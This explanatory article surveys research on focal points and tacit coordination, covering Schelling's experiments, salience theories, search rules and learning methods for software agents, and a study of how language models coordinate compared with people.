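# Focal points: how AI agents can coordinate without communicating

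## Why payoffs alone cannot tell separated agents what to choose

A focal point is an option that stands out to everyone involved in a choice, so people or machines that cannot communicate can still choose the same thing. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) named the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, and tried it out on informal groups of respondents. Computer scientists took it up in the 1990s for software agents and robots that lose contact with one another, and researchers now ask whether language models find focal points too. All of this work starts from the problem that the rewards may give no reason to prefer one option to another.

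In one of Schelling's tasks, two people who cannot communicate each divide $100 into two piles, A and B. If both put the same amount in pile A, each gets $100. Otherwise neither gets anything. There are 101 ways to split the money in whole dollars, and matching on any of them wins the same prize. Of the 41 people Schelling asked, 36 split it fifty-fifty.

Game theorists call this a pure coordination game because the players earn the same reward for any matching choice and nothing otherwise. They usually predict play using the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If one player puts $37 in pile A, the other does best by doing the same, so 37–63 is an equilibrium. The same is true of every other split, so the game has 101 equilibria in which each player makes a definite choice, and all of them pay the same. If the payoffs differed,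 a player could at least look for the best equilibrium. Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein (2010) point out in *Using focal point learning to improve human–machine tacit coordination* that game theory offers no answer when the options are of equal value and the players meet only once, without communicating.

The players cannot work out which split to choose from the payoff matrix alone. This is a table in which one player's options form the rows, the other's form the columns, and each cell holds the rewards. Kraus and Rosenschein (1991), in *The Role of Representation in Interaction*, explain that nothing in the game fixes the order of the rows and columns. In the two-piles game, one player may list the splits from 0 to 100, which puts the prizes along the diagonal, with the fifty-fifty split in the middle and zeros everywhere off the diagonal. The partner may list the splits in some other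 order, which scatters the prizes over the table, one to each row and one to each column. Because both tables describe the same game, a rule such as "choose the middle cell" would lead the two players to different splits.

Kraus and Rosenschein also reject the obvious fix of stipulating an order for the actions in the payoff table. Two agents who meet each build their own table of the situation in private. Suppose that one agent can lift or break something while the other can push or clean. No natural order pairs lifting with pushing, so a rule based on positions in the table gives the agents no common way to choose.

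The 50–50 split stands out because its two piles are equal, but the payoff matrix doesn't include that fact. If we replaced the 101 splits with arbitrary symbols, the payoffs would not change, but the reason for choosing the middle one would disappear. Kraus and Rosenschein concluded that agents need a description of the options themselves, and they wrote a search algorithm that works on such descriptions.

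Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* that two players who cannot use labels match with probability only 1/n when choosing among n options. Such players have neutral strategies, meaning that renaming the options leaves the strategy unchanged. A neutral player cannot give heads a higher probability than tails, because swapping the two names would then change the strategy. The same holds for any pair of options, so each option must get probability 1/n. Two neutral players therefore both choose a given option with probability 1/n², which adds up to 1/n over all n options. For the two piles, that is just under 1 percent. A player cannot guarantee a better chance with any other strategy, because every option has a 1/n chance of matching a partner who chooses uniformly.

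### How far people beat chance

To compare real players with this baseline, researchers use the agreement rate, the probability that two players drawn at random from a group chose the same option. If m of the N players chose a particular option, that option accounts for m(m − 1) of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of players. Hence

agreement rate = Σ m(m − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where the sum runs over all the options.

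Schelling asked people to check one of sixteen squares in a four-by-four grid, with a prize if everyone checked the same one. Of 41 respondents, 24 chose the upper-left square. The chance that two randomly picked respondents both chose it is 24 × 23 / (41 × 40) = 0.337, while two people choosing uniformly at random would match with probability 1/16 = 0.0625. Another 14 respondents chose from the other three squares on the same diagonal, so some of them must also have matched each other. Counting those matches, the chance that two respondents chose the same square was at least 0.368.

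*Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024) calculates a normalised coordination index (NCI) by multiplying the agreement rate by the number of options. Random choice gives an NCI of 1. In the grid task, matches on the upper-left square alone give an NCI of about 5.4. The index cannot exceed the number of options, so it is a poor way to compare games with different numbers of options. When Schelling asked people to choose heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. Two of them drawn at random would have matched 75 percent of the time, far more often than in the grid task, yet the NCI is only 1.5.

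People also coordinated well on most of Schelling's other tasks. When told to meet a stranger in New York City, more than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Schelling suspected that the choice of station reflected his respondents' location in New Haven, Connecticut. When asked to write any positive number, two-fifths wrote 1. But when he offered a list of six numbers, 7 was only slightly more popular than 100, and 13 came third. The groups were small and Schelling called the sample unscientific, but margins like those in the grid and the two piles are hard to attribute to chance.

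He thought a focal point had to be unique as well as prominent. In one test he gave people a map with a single house and many crossroads and asked where they would go to find a partner. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one. Houses may catch the eye more than crossroads, but if the map had three equally prominent houses, two people who each chose a house would have a one in three chance of meeting.

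### Salience, and two accounts of how people use it

Salience is the degree to which an option stands out to a player for reasons other than its payoff. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) studied it under controlled conditions by giving two groups open questions such as "choose a year" or "choose a mountain". One group tried to match a partner's answer. The other group, in what is known as the picking condition, got no reward for matching. Answers matched significantly more often in the first group, so shared habits of mind cannot be the whole explanation, and people must also change their answers when they have a reason to match.

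Mehta and colleagues distinguish three sources of agreement. An option has primary salience if people tend to name it even when they gain nothing by matching. It has secondary salience if players choose it because they expect it to come to other people's minds. Someone asked for any year might name the year of their birth, but would drop that answer if they learned that a stranger had to match it. An option has Schelling salience if some rule picks it out as unique, such as the Eiffel Tower as a place to meet in Paris. A player can apply such a rule without predicting what others would name spontaneously.

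Two theories compete to explain how players get from salience to a choice. In the first, which economists call level-k or cognitive hierarchy theory, players differ in how many steps they reason about each other. Those at the lowest level choose whatever appeals to them. Players at each higher level predict the choice of those one level below and make their best reply to it. Coordination succeeds if enough people at the lowest level share an inclination and the others know it. In the second theory, team reasoning, each player looks for a rule that would serve both players if both followed it, and then follows it. A rule such as "choose the odd one out" can lead both players to an option that neither would have named unprompted.

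*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments designed to separate the theories. One strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. In the Netherlands, the options included Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Only 17 percent of players guessed that another person would pick Mannheim, but 44 percent chose it when they were trying to match. In England, the options included Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome, and Paris drew 51 percent of the guesses and 61 percent of the attempts to match. The Dutch players seem to have looked for the odd one out and the English players for the favourite. But the lists differed as well as the countries, so the comparison does not show why people use one method or the other.

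Gneezy and Rottenstreich varied the lists on purpose. Students in San Diego received three cards, two naming American presidents and one naming a Chinese city, and could win $5 by choosing the same card as a partner. They shuffled the cards so the order could not help them. Other students won $5 for agreeing on which card was the odd one out.

| Cards | Chose the city when trying to match | Chose the city as the different one | NCI when trying to match |
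|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 64% | 87% | 1.41 |
| Washington, Lincoln, Tianjin | 22% | 80% | 1.03 |
| Washington, Lincoln, Shanghai | 38% | 92% | 0.98 |

Most players chose the odd one out, a city, when the presidents were obscure. When the presidents were famous, players did no better than chance, although students had little trouble finding the city when asked directly. Gneezy and Rottenstreich conclude that famous options lead people to guess what others will favour instead of using team reasoning, even when such guesses cannot single out one answer.

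Players might also be making the best reply to a partner who chooses at random, which is a simpler explanation than team reasoning. *Focal points revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) used new games designed to distinguish the two explanations, and players' choices did not fit the simpler one.

### When the players prefer different outcomes

In all these games the players care only about matching. Schelling believed that focal points would also work when the players prefer to match on different options, because a player who holds out for the better prize usually ends up with nothing. He changed the heads-or-tails task so that two heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, while two tails paid A $2 and B $3. Of the 22 players in each role, 16 A's and 15 B's still chose heads. He took this as a sign that the disadvantaged player accepts the smaller prize.

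By the same figures, an A and a B drawn at random from those groups would have matched only 58 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent when the prizes were equal and 50 percent if both had tossed coins. Players did better with a stronger convention, alphabetical order. When three players had to write the letters A, B and C in the same order, with the largest prize for the player whose letter came first, 33 of 40 wrote ABC.

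In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) kept the labels the same and changed the payoffs. In one game, subjects imagined that they and a University of Chicago student were each choosing a Chicago skyscraper to go to (instructions in the *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"*). Players in these experiments often coordinated on the salient label when payoffs were equal, but often failed to coordinate when payoffs differed even minutely. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, note that in the two-option games a payoff difference of only two percent reduced coordination below the rate expected from random choice. This can happen when the two sides prefer different options. If each side chooses its own preferred option 70 percent of the time, they match in only 42 percent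 of cases.

Crawford and colleagues explained their results with a level-k model in which labels only break ties, so any difference in payoff overrides them. Isoni and colleagues think this is too extreme, and cite a pair of games that Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden ran. Each game had three options, none with a salient label. The first option paid the players 10 and 9, and the second paid them 9 and 10. When the third paid 9 to each, 69 percent chose it, although the level-k model implies that nobody above the lowest level should. When it paid 9 and 8, one unit less to one player, only 5.6 percent chose it. Team reasoning implies that players should choose the third option in this game too, because players who pick at random between the first two match half the time and average 4.75 each, while a pair who both choose the third get 9 and 8. Neither theory fits both games.

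Higher stakes do not solve the problem. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger prizes raised coordination on the salient label when payoffs were equal but made no difference when they were unequal.

Isoni and colleagues wondered whether laboratory games exaggerate the effect by displaying everyone's payoffs so exactly. In their experiment, two players saw a grid with two discs and a base for each player. Each player claimed discs without communicating. If both claimed the same disc, neither earned anything; otherwise, each earned the value of the discs they had claimed. In some games each disc lay closer to a different base, which suggested an obvious division, while in others both discs lay halfway between the bases. One of their earlier studies, which used the same kind of grid, had found that such cues helped players coordinate even when their interests conflicted, though less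 than when there was no conflict.

This time the researchers also varied what the players knew. They expected the cue to regain its effect once players could no longer see that their interests clashed, but it mostly did not. Players who knew only their own payoffs let them influence their choices, though this could not help them coordinate, and they did no better than players who could see the conflict. Players who knew no exact payoffs used the cue more, but still coordinated less well than players who knew that the payoffs were equal.

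More salient labels can restore some of the lost coordination. Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, gave different groups of players labels of different salience. The more salient labels improved coordination in games where the degree of conflict was the same whichever option the players matched on, but not in games where some outcomes were more unequal or more efficient than others.

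## Rules that let software agents search for focal points

Kraus and Rosenschein wanted a search method for machines that lose contact in places their designers have never seen. They imagined robots working together on Mars that lose their radio link to interference. The robots must meet to restore it, and each has to decide alone where to go. Their designers did not know the terrain well enough to choose a meeting place in advance. A robot may also have to coordinate with a human. One of the Mars workers could be an astronaut, and a robot that finds a lost item while cleaning an auditorium has to put it where the owner will look the next day.

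Schelling had set people a similar task, in which two parachutists land in different parts of an area with roads, houses, a river and a single bridge. Most people went to the bridge. A rule that picks the only bridge is easy to program, but almost every option is unique in some way. Among the ways to split $100, 10–90 is the only one in which both piles hold a square number of tens and the first pile is smaller. The split 16–84 matches 1916 and 1984, the only two years of the twentieth century whose last two digits add to 100 and in which Americans elected presidents with surnames of equal length, Wilson and Reagan. Nobody would expect a partner to think of that. Kraus and Rosenschein concluded that a focal point has to be easy to find as well as special, so their algorithm records how long each candidate took to find.

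### The four rules

The agent starts with a list of objects, a list of properties, and a set of facts about which objects have which properties. It need not store facts that it can easily compute. For example, an agent whose list of objects includes the numbers 5 and 6 can easily work out that 5 is less than 6. Which facts are easy to compute depends on the machine. A computer with special chess hardware might instantly check whether a position can arise in play. In the table, "P(x) ∈\* Facts" means that the agent has stored the fact that x has property P or can easily compute it, and "∉\*" means that the agent has not stored the fact and cannot easily compute it.

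| Rule | Object x is a candidate if | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | it is the only object known to have P | P(x) ∈\* Facts, and P(y) ∉\* Facts for every y ≠ x | the only bridge |
| Uniqueness complement | it is the only object not known to have P | P(x) ∉\* Facts, and P(y) ∈\* Facts for every y ≠ x | John, when everyone else is known to be a Democrat |
| Centrality | the other objects with P lie symmetrically around it | P(x) ∈\* Facts, and for every y ≠ x with P(y) ∈\* Facts there is a z ≠ y with P(z) ∈\* Facts and y − x = x − z | 50 among the whole numbers from 0 to 100 |
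| Extremeness | it stands in relation P to every other object, and none stands in that relation to it | P(x, y) ∈\* Facts and P(y, x) ∉\* Facts for every y ≠ x | 1 among the numbers from 1 to 10,000, where P is "less than" |

All four conditions depend on what the agent knows. A robot that has seen one bridge treats it as unique even if there is another behind the next hill. John may well be a Democrat too. He stands out only because the agent has no information about him.

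The fifty-fifty split qualifies under the uniqueness rule because it is the only split with equal piles. Kraus and Rosenschein also let the agent apply the rules to something related to an object rather than the object itself. If Smith, Jones and Brown are all famous, fame doesn't make any of them unique, but Smith becomes a candidate if Smith is the only one with a famous father.

They thought the rules covered Schelling's examples well but did not claim the list was complete. For instance, the rules cannot explain why most people choose heads over tails. Both are candidates because heads is the only side with a head and tails is the only side without one.

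### Searching step by step

Classical logic doesn't represent the time that reasoning takes, so a conclusion derived in one line has the same standing as one that needs a thousand. Kraus and Rosenschein therefore used step logic, which Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin, Michael Miller and Donald Perlis had developed for agents that reason in real time. Each step lasts roughly as long as a single inference. The agent applies all its inference rules at once, but only to what it believed at the previous step. If it knows that a building is a white house and that white houses are big, it concludes at the next step that the building is big. It can use the building's size to infer anything else only after that step.

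The search for focal points runs as follows.

1. The agent applies the four rules to the objects it knows, using single properties and their negations, such as "red" and "not red".
2. It adds every combination of two properties, such as "red and a house", and applies the rules again.
3. It adds combinations of three properties, and so on, while also taking in any new objects it has observed or worked out.
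4. It stops at a depth chosen in advance to suit the time available.
5. It discards candidates that no longer satisfy a rule, and of the rest keeps those it found earliest.

Suppose the agent sees one red house, two white houses and two red bridges. No single property picks out one object, since three are red, two are white, three are houses and two are bridges. At the second step, which combines two properties, only "red and a house" picks out a single object. Two agents that search this far will both go to the red house. An agent that stops after the first step has no candidate, and if it chooses at random it will meet its partner one time in five.

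The number of combinations grows quickly, which is one reason to set a limit. Ten properties and their negations make 20 starting conditions, which give 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, although a few of these contradict themselves. With so many descriptions, the agent will eventually find a way to single out almost any object. Candidates found this late are the equivalent of the 16–84 split, and the preference for early candidates keeps them from competing with obvious ones.

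A candidate also has to keep the property that makes it stand out until the search ends. An agent asked for a positive whole number may begin by considering only those from 1 to 10,000, where 1 is the smallest and 10,000 the largest. It also knows that adding one to any whole number gives another, so its list grows. Once 10,001 appears, 10,000 is no longer the largest, and each later maximum is replaced in the same way. The number 1 remains the smallest throughout, so at the end it has held its position longest. It was also the most popular choice among Schelling's respondents.

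If an object loses the property that made it stand out and later qualifies through a different one, the agent counts it as a candidate only from the later step. Kraus and Rosenschein reasoned that a partner may not have searched as deeply, so the partner is most likely to have also found the earliest surviving candidate. They also considered giving some credit to objects that were candidates for much of the search but had dropped out by the end, and left that idea for later work.

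### Breaking ties

The algorithm can end with several candidates. Suppose two agents both know of a white bridge, a red house and two white houses. At the first step, the bridge stands out as the only bridge and the red house as the only red object. If each agent picks one of these two at random, they meet half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if they pick from all four objects. Kraus and Rosenschein pointed out that, in general, a shorter list improves the odds even if it does not settle the choice.

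Searching deeper will not separate the bridge from the red house. If we swap "white" with "house" and "red" with "bridge" in the list of facts, the white bridge becomes a red house, the red house becomes a white bridge, and the white houses stay the same. So any combination of properties that identifies the bridge has a counterpart, found at the same step, that identifies the red house.

Kraus and Rosenschein suggested ranking the rules, for example by placing uniqueness above extremeness. That does not help here either. The bridge is the only bridge and the only object that is not a house, while the red house is the only red object and the only one that is not white. Both qualify under uniqueness and under uniqueness complement, so ranking those two rules cannot decide between them. A ranking would help if all three houses were white and one was the tallest object in view. The bridge would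 then be unique and the tall house merely extreme, so two agents that put uniqueness first would both go to the bridge.

The task can also break a tie. In another of Schelling's puzzles, five candidates have received 19, 28, 15, 29 and 9 votes in a first round, and each player wins money by voting for whoever wins the second. The candidates with 29 and 9 votes are both extreme, but having the most votes matters more in an election than having the fewest, and Schelling's respondents chose the one with 29. Similarly, the tallest person is the natural choice if the task calls for a basketball player, and the shortest if it calls for a jockey. If one person in a group is the only swimmer and another is the only blond, the swimmer is the better guess when the task is to choose someone to help move furniture.

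For the bridge and the red house, a designer might rank the kind of place above its colour when arranging a meeting, because travellers have to cross bridges. Agents that share this ranking will always meet at the bridge. But if one agent ranks kind first and the other ranks colour first, they will never meet, which is worse than choosing at random. Kraus and Rosenschein did not explain how an agent could work out for itself which properties are relevant to an action.

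A single message can create a focal point too. In a variation on the two-piles game, one contestant shouts "60–40!" on the way to the isolation booth. That split is now unique because it is the only one the partner has mentioned. The host can also single out a split by visiting both contestants and advising each to choose 37–63. By this reasoning, the last place the Mars robots named before losing contact would be a strong candidate. The 1991 algorithm did not cover messages, but "mentioned by my partner" would fit the uniqueness rule.

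### Payoffs and simulations

The four rules ignore how much each option is worth. In 1991, Kraus and Rosenschein suggested that decision theory might suit cases where outcomes have different values. They pursued this idea with Maier Fenster in *Exploiting focal points among alternative solutions* (2000), which compares an approach based on decision theory with one based on step logic.

In decision theory, an agent multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose a meeting at the bridge is worth 10 and a meeting at the red house is worth 14, and the agent thinks its partner has a 60 percent chance of going to the bridge and a 40 percent chance of going to the house. The bridge then has an expected value of 6 and the house 5.6, so the agent goes to the bridge. If a meeting at the house were worth 16, the house's expected value would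 be 6.4 and the agent would go there instead. But a partner who makes similar calculations would also be more likely to go to the house, so the agent should revise its probabilities when the payoffs change.

Kraus, Rosenschein and Fenster found that the decision-theoretic approach accounts for the agents' payoffs more naturally, while step logic better represents how hard a solution is to find. An expected-value calculation already includes the payoff but has no natural place for the amount of reasoning behind each option. Step logic reflects that difficulty by recording when the agent found each candidate, but it doesn't record the candidate's payoff.

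*Coordination without Communication* (Fenster, Kraus and Rosenschein, 1995) tested focal-point techniques in simulations on randomly generated domains, and the 2000 paper did the same for both of its approaches. Both sets of results suggested that focal points are an effective heuristic for coordination. Randomly generated domains are a fairer test than hand-picked puzzles because they may contain no object that stands out, or several.

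The main simulated task was a rendezvous in which two robots had to choose the same object from a small set of objects with various properties. According to Zuckerman and colleagues, the algorithm converged on focal points in "a very high percentage of cases". They add that the researchers had tailored the algorithm to this game.

A rough calculation shows how much such tailoring could matter. Suppose there are five objects and ten properties, and each object has each property with probability one half. A property singles out an object if exactly one of the five has it or exactly one lacks it, which happens 31 percent of the time. At least one of the ten properties does this about 98 percent of the time, so agents rarely lack a candidate and more often have too many. If both agents choose at random among the objects that stand out, they match about 49 percent of the time, compared with 20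 percent for random choice among all five. If the designer instead gives them a shared ranking of the properties, and both use the highest-ranked property that singles out an object, they match about 98 percent of the time.

### Do identical agents have to agree?

Two of the original researchers later criticized their own work. Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein (2007) point out in *Using Focal Point Learning to Improve Tactic Coordination in Human-Machine Interactions* that both agents in the earlier research ran the same program for finding focal points. Three years later, Zuckerman and colleagues wrote that the successful results were "not very surprising", since two agents running the same algorithm would necessarily reach the same solution, though they acknowledged that the designers had not hard-wired the answer.

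The criticism is overstated. Two agents with the same information and the same search depth will find the same candidates, because the procedure is deterministic, but they may find more than one. Agents running identical programs still miss each other half the time when they have to choose at random between the white bridge and the red house. The programmer cannot fix this by telling both agents to take the first candidate, because each may have stored its candidates in a different order. The same problem arose with the rows and columns of the payoff matrix.

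The agents may also have different information, in which case a tie-breaking rule that would otherwise guarantee a meeting can guarantee that they miss each other. Suppose two agents run the same program, which prefers bridges to coloured houses as meeting places. Both know of a white bridge and a red house, but one has also noticed a second white bridge. For that agent, only the red house is still unique, so it goes there. The other knows of only one bridge and goes to it. Without the preference for bridges, the second agent would choose at random between the bridge and the red house, and they would meet half the time.

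Differences in search depth do less harm. Kraus and Rosenschein state that, with a small change, their algorithm produces the same candidates for two agents that search to different depths, provided each knows the other's depth. Even without that knowledge, the preference for early candidates helps the agents agree somewhat. If the objects and facts stay the same, whatever stands out at the first step still stands out at the tenth, so an agent that stops early and one that continues will keep the same candidates.

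This can fail if one agent stops before it has found anything, as in the example with the red bridges, or if the set of objects grows during the search. In the number task, an agent that stops after the first step still has both 1 and 10,000 on its list, while a partner that continues has only 1. If the agent that stopped early chooses at random, they match half the time.

Kraus and Rosenschein also planned to study agents that could eventually derive the same conclusions but store their knowledge in different forms. One robot might have "chapel" among its basic properties, while another recognises a chapel only as a building that is small, white and pointed. The chapel could then become a candidate at the first step for one robot and at the third step for the other. If another object stands out to the second robot at the second step, that robot will go to that object instead. How soon an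 agent finds an object depends on its vocabulary, so finding an object early is a good guide to a partner's choice only if the partner describes the world similarly.

Roboticists have studied more realistic versions of the rendezvous problem. *What to do When You're Lost at the Zoo* deals with robots that are in an unknown environment, share no map and cannot communicate until they meet. The robots have to pick out landmarks that could serve as meeting points, then decide which one to visit at the appointed time. The researchers measure how long the robots take to meet under conditions such as noisy sensors and environments of different sizes. Noisy sensors can make two robots disagree about which landmarks stand out, even if they run the same software.

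The criticism does hold for robots that have the same designer and perceive the same objects. The designer could tell both to go to the northernmost object, and they would meet just as reliably as with any rule based on uniqueness or centrality. Success between such robots therefore does not show that these four rules are better than an arbitrary convention. The rules have a clearer advantage when nobody can program both partners, as with the astronaut on Mars or the owner of the lost item, but only if people choose the options the rules pick out.

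## Learning which options people find salient

The four rules produce a list of options that might stand out, but they don't show which one people will choose. One way to find out is to record people's choices and train a program on them, as Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein did with a method they called Focal Point Learning. Another possible source of this information is a language model, because its training text contains a lot about what people notice and like, although nobody collected it for this purpose.

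### Scoring the options

Zuckerman and colleagues gave their learning program four scores for each option instead of a full description of each game. They expected training on full descriptions and people's choices to work badly, because people's answers are noisy and two people often choose differently in the same game. The centrality and extremeness scores come from the earlier rules, and singularity combines the two uniqueness rules. The fourth score, firstness, is new and favours the option that comes first in a list or lies closest to the player.

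A game with three options is represented as a row of twelve scores. The classifier, a program that learns to predict which option a person will choose, receives these scores but not the colours or shapes themselves. It learns from the recorded choices how much weight to give each score.

Someone still has to decide what the scores mean in each new game. Suppose two players must pick the same number from the list 15, 18, 100, 8, 13. Zuckerman and colleagues score it like this:

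| Number | Why it might stand out | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | first in the list; one of only two odd numbers | 2 |
| 18 | no reason | 0 |
| 100 | middle of the list; largest; only one with three digits | 3 |
| 8 | smallest; only one with a single digit | 2 |
| 13 | one of only two odd numbers; only prime | 2 |

These totals are sums, whereas their formula divides each sum by the number of rules. That would give 100 a score of 0.75 and the next-highest numbers 0.5, without changing the order. The gap between the top two scores, which they call the focality difference, indicates how easy the game should be. The scores depend heavily on the designer's taste. A designer who ignored prime numbers would give 13 one point less, and one who noticed that 100 is the only square and 8 the only cube would give each of them one point more.

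### What training added

The researchers tried the method on three games with equal payoffs for every match.

| Game | Players | Random guessing | Gain over training on raw descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of three piles of money on a coloured 5 × 5 board | over 275 | 33% | 28 points |
| Elect one of five candidates who differ in sex, age, height and profession | 82 | 20% | 22 points |
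| Choose one of seven shapes in a row | 78 | 14% | 18 points |

Internet users played about 3,000 rounds of the pile game, and students played the other two on paper. The programs learned from two-thirds of the answers and predicted the rest. Those trained on raw descriptions did only 5 to 10 points better than random guessing. An untrained agent that chose the option with the highest score did better, and Focal Point Learning's success rate was 35 percent higher than that agent's.

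A program that predicts people well can be a better partner than another person, because it can always name the most popular option. In Schelling's coin task, a program that always answered heads would have matched 86 percent of respondents, while two respondents picked at random would have matched only 75 percent of the time. Zuckerman and colleagues do not report how often two people matched in their games, so we can't tell how much room for improvement their agents had.

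In the pile game, the trained agent matched people 78.3 percent of the time when the focality difference was above 0.35, and 75 percent when it was between 0.3 and 0.35. When several options had similar scores, the untrained agent did no better than guessing.

The scores also helped when the game changed. The researchers replaced the three colours with four black-and-white textures and the 5 × 5 board with a 6 × 4 one, then collected new answers from students. Without retraining, the trained agent still matched about 62 percent of the time, around 5 percentage points less than before. The untrained rules matched about 45 percent of the time, and the program trained on raw descriptions fell to the level of random guessing. Being the nearest pile means much the same on any board, but little of what a program learns about particular squares and colours applies to a new one.

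A harder version let players meet on any of eight squares, which showed trees, grass, stones or lakes. The trained agent was right only 34 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for training on raw descriptions and 12.5 percent for guessing.

### Salience depends on the group

Two groups can each coordinate well internally but less well with each other. Zuckerman and colleagues repeated Schelling's sixteen-square task with 81 students who write from right to left. Forty chose the upper-left square, as most of Schelling's respondents had, but 32 chose the upper-right. Two of these students would have matched at least 39 percent of the time, about as often as two of Schelling's respondents. But a student paired with one of Schelling's respondents would have matched on the upper-left square only 29 percent of the time, and rarely on any other square.

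A familiar name can have a similar effect. In the election game, 16 percent of students chose the second candidate when the candidates were identified by number. The share rose to 27 percent when the second candidate was named Cohen and the others Brown, Jones, Mitchell and White. The experiment took place in Israel, where Cohen is one of the most common surnames.

Professional habits also affect which options people find salient. In a trial of the pile game, some graduate students preferred piles in their own row or column even when another pile was fewer steps away. They worked in robotics, where it helps to turn a robot as little as possible, and knew that their partners came from the same class.

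The order of the options also helps explain why people prefer heads to tails, a preference the original four rules could not explain. When the question was "Heads or Tails?", 23 people chose heads and 7 chose tails. When it was "Tails or Heads?", 13 chose heads and 16 chose tails.

Designers can add such knowledge by hand. A small bonus to Cohen's singularity score raised the agent's success rate by 9 percent. But this works only if the designer already knows which names are familiar to the players. A language model may have picked up that sort of knowledge from its training text.

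### Language models agree even without a reason to

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues tested more than 20 models on questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had 14 questions and three sets of instructions: pick an option, guess what someone else would choose, or coordinate with a partner. The models answered each question 90 times, 30 in each of three random orders. The main results cover seven open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, because their full written reasoning is visible. These models are well behind the best current ones.

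The table shows the average NCI for people and for two model families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Choosing at random gives an NCI of 1.

| City and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
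| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People agreed little when they picked an option without trying to match others. Their agreement index rose by 65 percent in Amsterdam and 82 percent in Nottingham when they tried to coordinate. The models' index was already high before they had any reason to match, and it rose by only 8 to 13 percent when they tried to coordinate, so most of their agreement seems to come from shared habits.

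One such habit is to choose the first option in the list. A model that always did this would score at least 1.63 on a question with five options, because its 90 runs use only three orderings of the list. If the list were reshuffled for every run, it would score about 1. Some of the models' apparent advantage over people may therefore come from the design of the test.

The human results fit the earlier sign that English players aimed for the favourite and Dutch players for the odd one out. In Nottingham, people agreed almost as often when guessing as when coordinating. In Amsterdam, guessing raised agreement only a little, far less than coordinating did.

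Aharon and colleagues write that people clearly outperformed the models in Nottingham. Their main comparison pools models from different families, which lowers the models' index because different families tend to settle on different options. They also write that people clearly outperformed models from a single family, but the averages above do not support this for Llama.

### Agreeing with each other is not the same as matching people

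People's and models' answers differ more than the averages suggest. Asked to coordinate on Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada or Ontario, people in Nottingham favoured Florida, while the models mostly chose whichever option came first. When the options were prizes, people overwhelmingly chose "win money" and the models most often chose "win chocolate". When the options were 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people who were guessing tended to choose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Like the 16–84 split of $100, 1979 is unique in a way that few people would notice.

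To look for a pattern, Aharon and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label each answer according to the four original rules. In Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, tended to choose options labelled central, while people drew on every rule except uniqueness complement. The researchers think this preference helps explain the models' weaker results there. The evidence is indirect, because it's hard to say what makes a state or prize central, and another language model decided which ones were.

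The models' instructions also said that their partner was another language model. Choosing chocolate was a poor way to match the people in Nottingham, but the models were not told to match people.

Aharon and colleagues then tried three additions to the instructions. In the "saliency" prompt, they recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others. In the "all-features" prompt, they explained and ranked the four original rules. In the "culture" prompt, they told the model that it and its partner were from the city in question, and asked for the option that people from there would like. Only the "culture" prompt reliably increased agreement. In Nottingham, it raised the coordination index from 2.50 to 2.66 for Llama and from 2.14 to 2.31 for Qwen, while the other two prompts lowered the index for both models. But the "culture" prompt also changed the partner from a language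 model to a human, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from mentioning the city.

The "culture" prompt worked best where most people share a preference. In one question, the options were five times of the week, and people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night. The models had split their answers between two options, but with the prompt they nearly always chose Saturday night, for an index of 4.74 out of 5.

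The results of the "saliency" prompt show that agreement among models can be misleading. On the question about states, the prompt raised the models' index to 2.86, almost equal to people's 2.88, but the models chose Ontario, the only Canadian option, while people had chosen Florida. On the question about prizes, the prompt made "win nothing" the models' most common choice. On both questions, models agree well with each other and so do people, but a model and a person would rarely match.

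Aharon and colleagues tested this more directly by mixing answers from people and GPT-oss-120B. The table shows how far the mixed group's coordination index was above or below that of people alone.

| Prompt | Amsterdam | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | −0.54 | −0.87 |
| Saliency | +0.01 | −1.04 |
| All-features | −0.06 | −0.66 |
| Culture | −0.09 | −0.49 |

We can use these figures to estimate how often a person and the model matched. If the group was half people and half model runs, half of all pairs were a person and a run, a quarter were two people and a quarter were two runs. In Nottingham, people alone scored 2.18, so without any added prompt the mixed group scored about 1.31. If the model's runs matched each other only as often as chance, the person–model pairs scored about 1.03. If the runs matched more often than that, as they probably did, the person–model pairs scored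 lower, and a person and the model matched less often than two players choosing at random. The "culture" prompt reduced the loss, but in Nottingham the mixed group still did worse than people on their own.

### Longer reasoning did not help

Raising GPT-oss's reasoning setting from low to medium or high brought no clear gain in coordination and sometimes made it worse. Aharon and colleagues had expected an improvement, because earlier research suggested that more reasoning helps people coordinate. The larger model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option anyway. Because the lists were in random order, an option's position was little help in predicting what a partner would choose.

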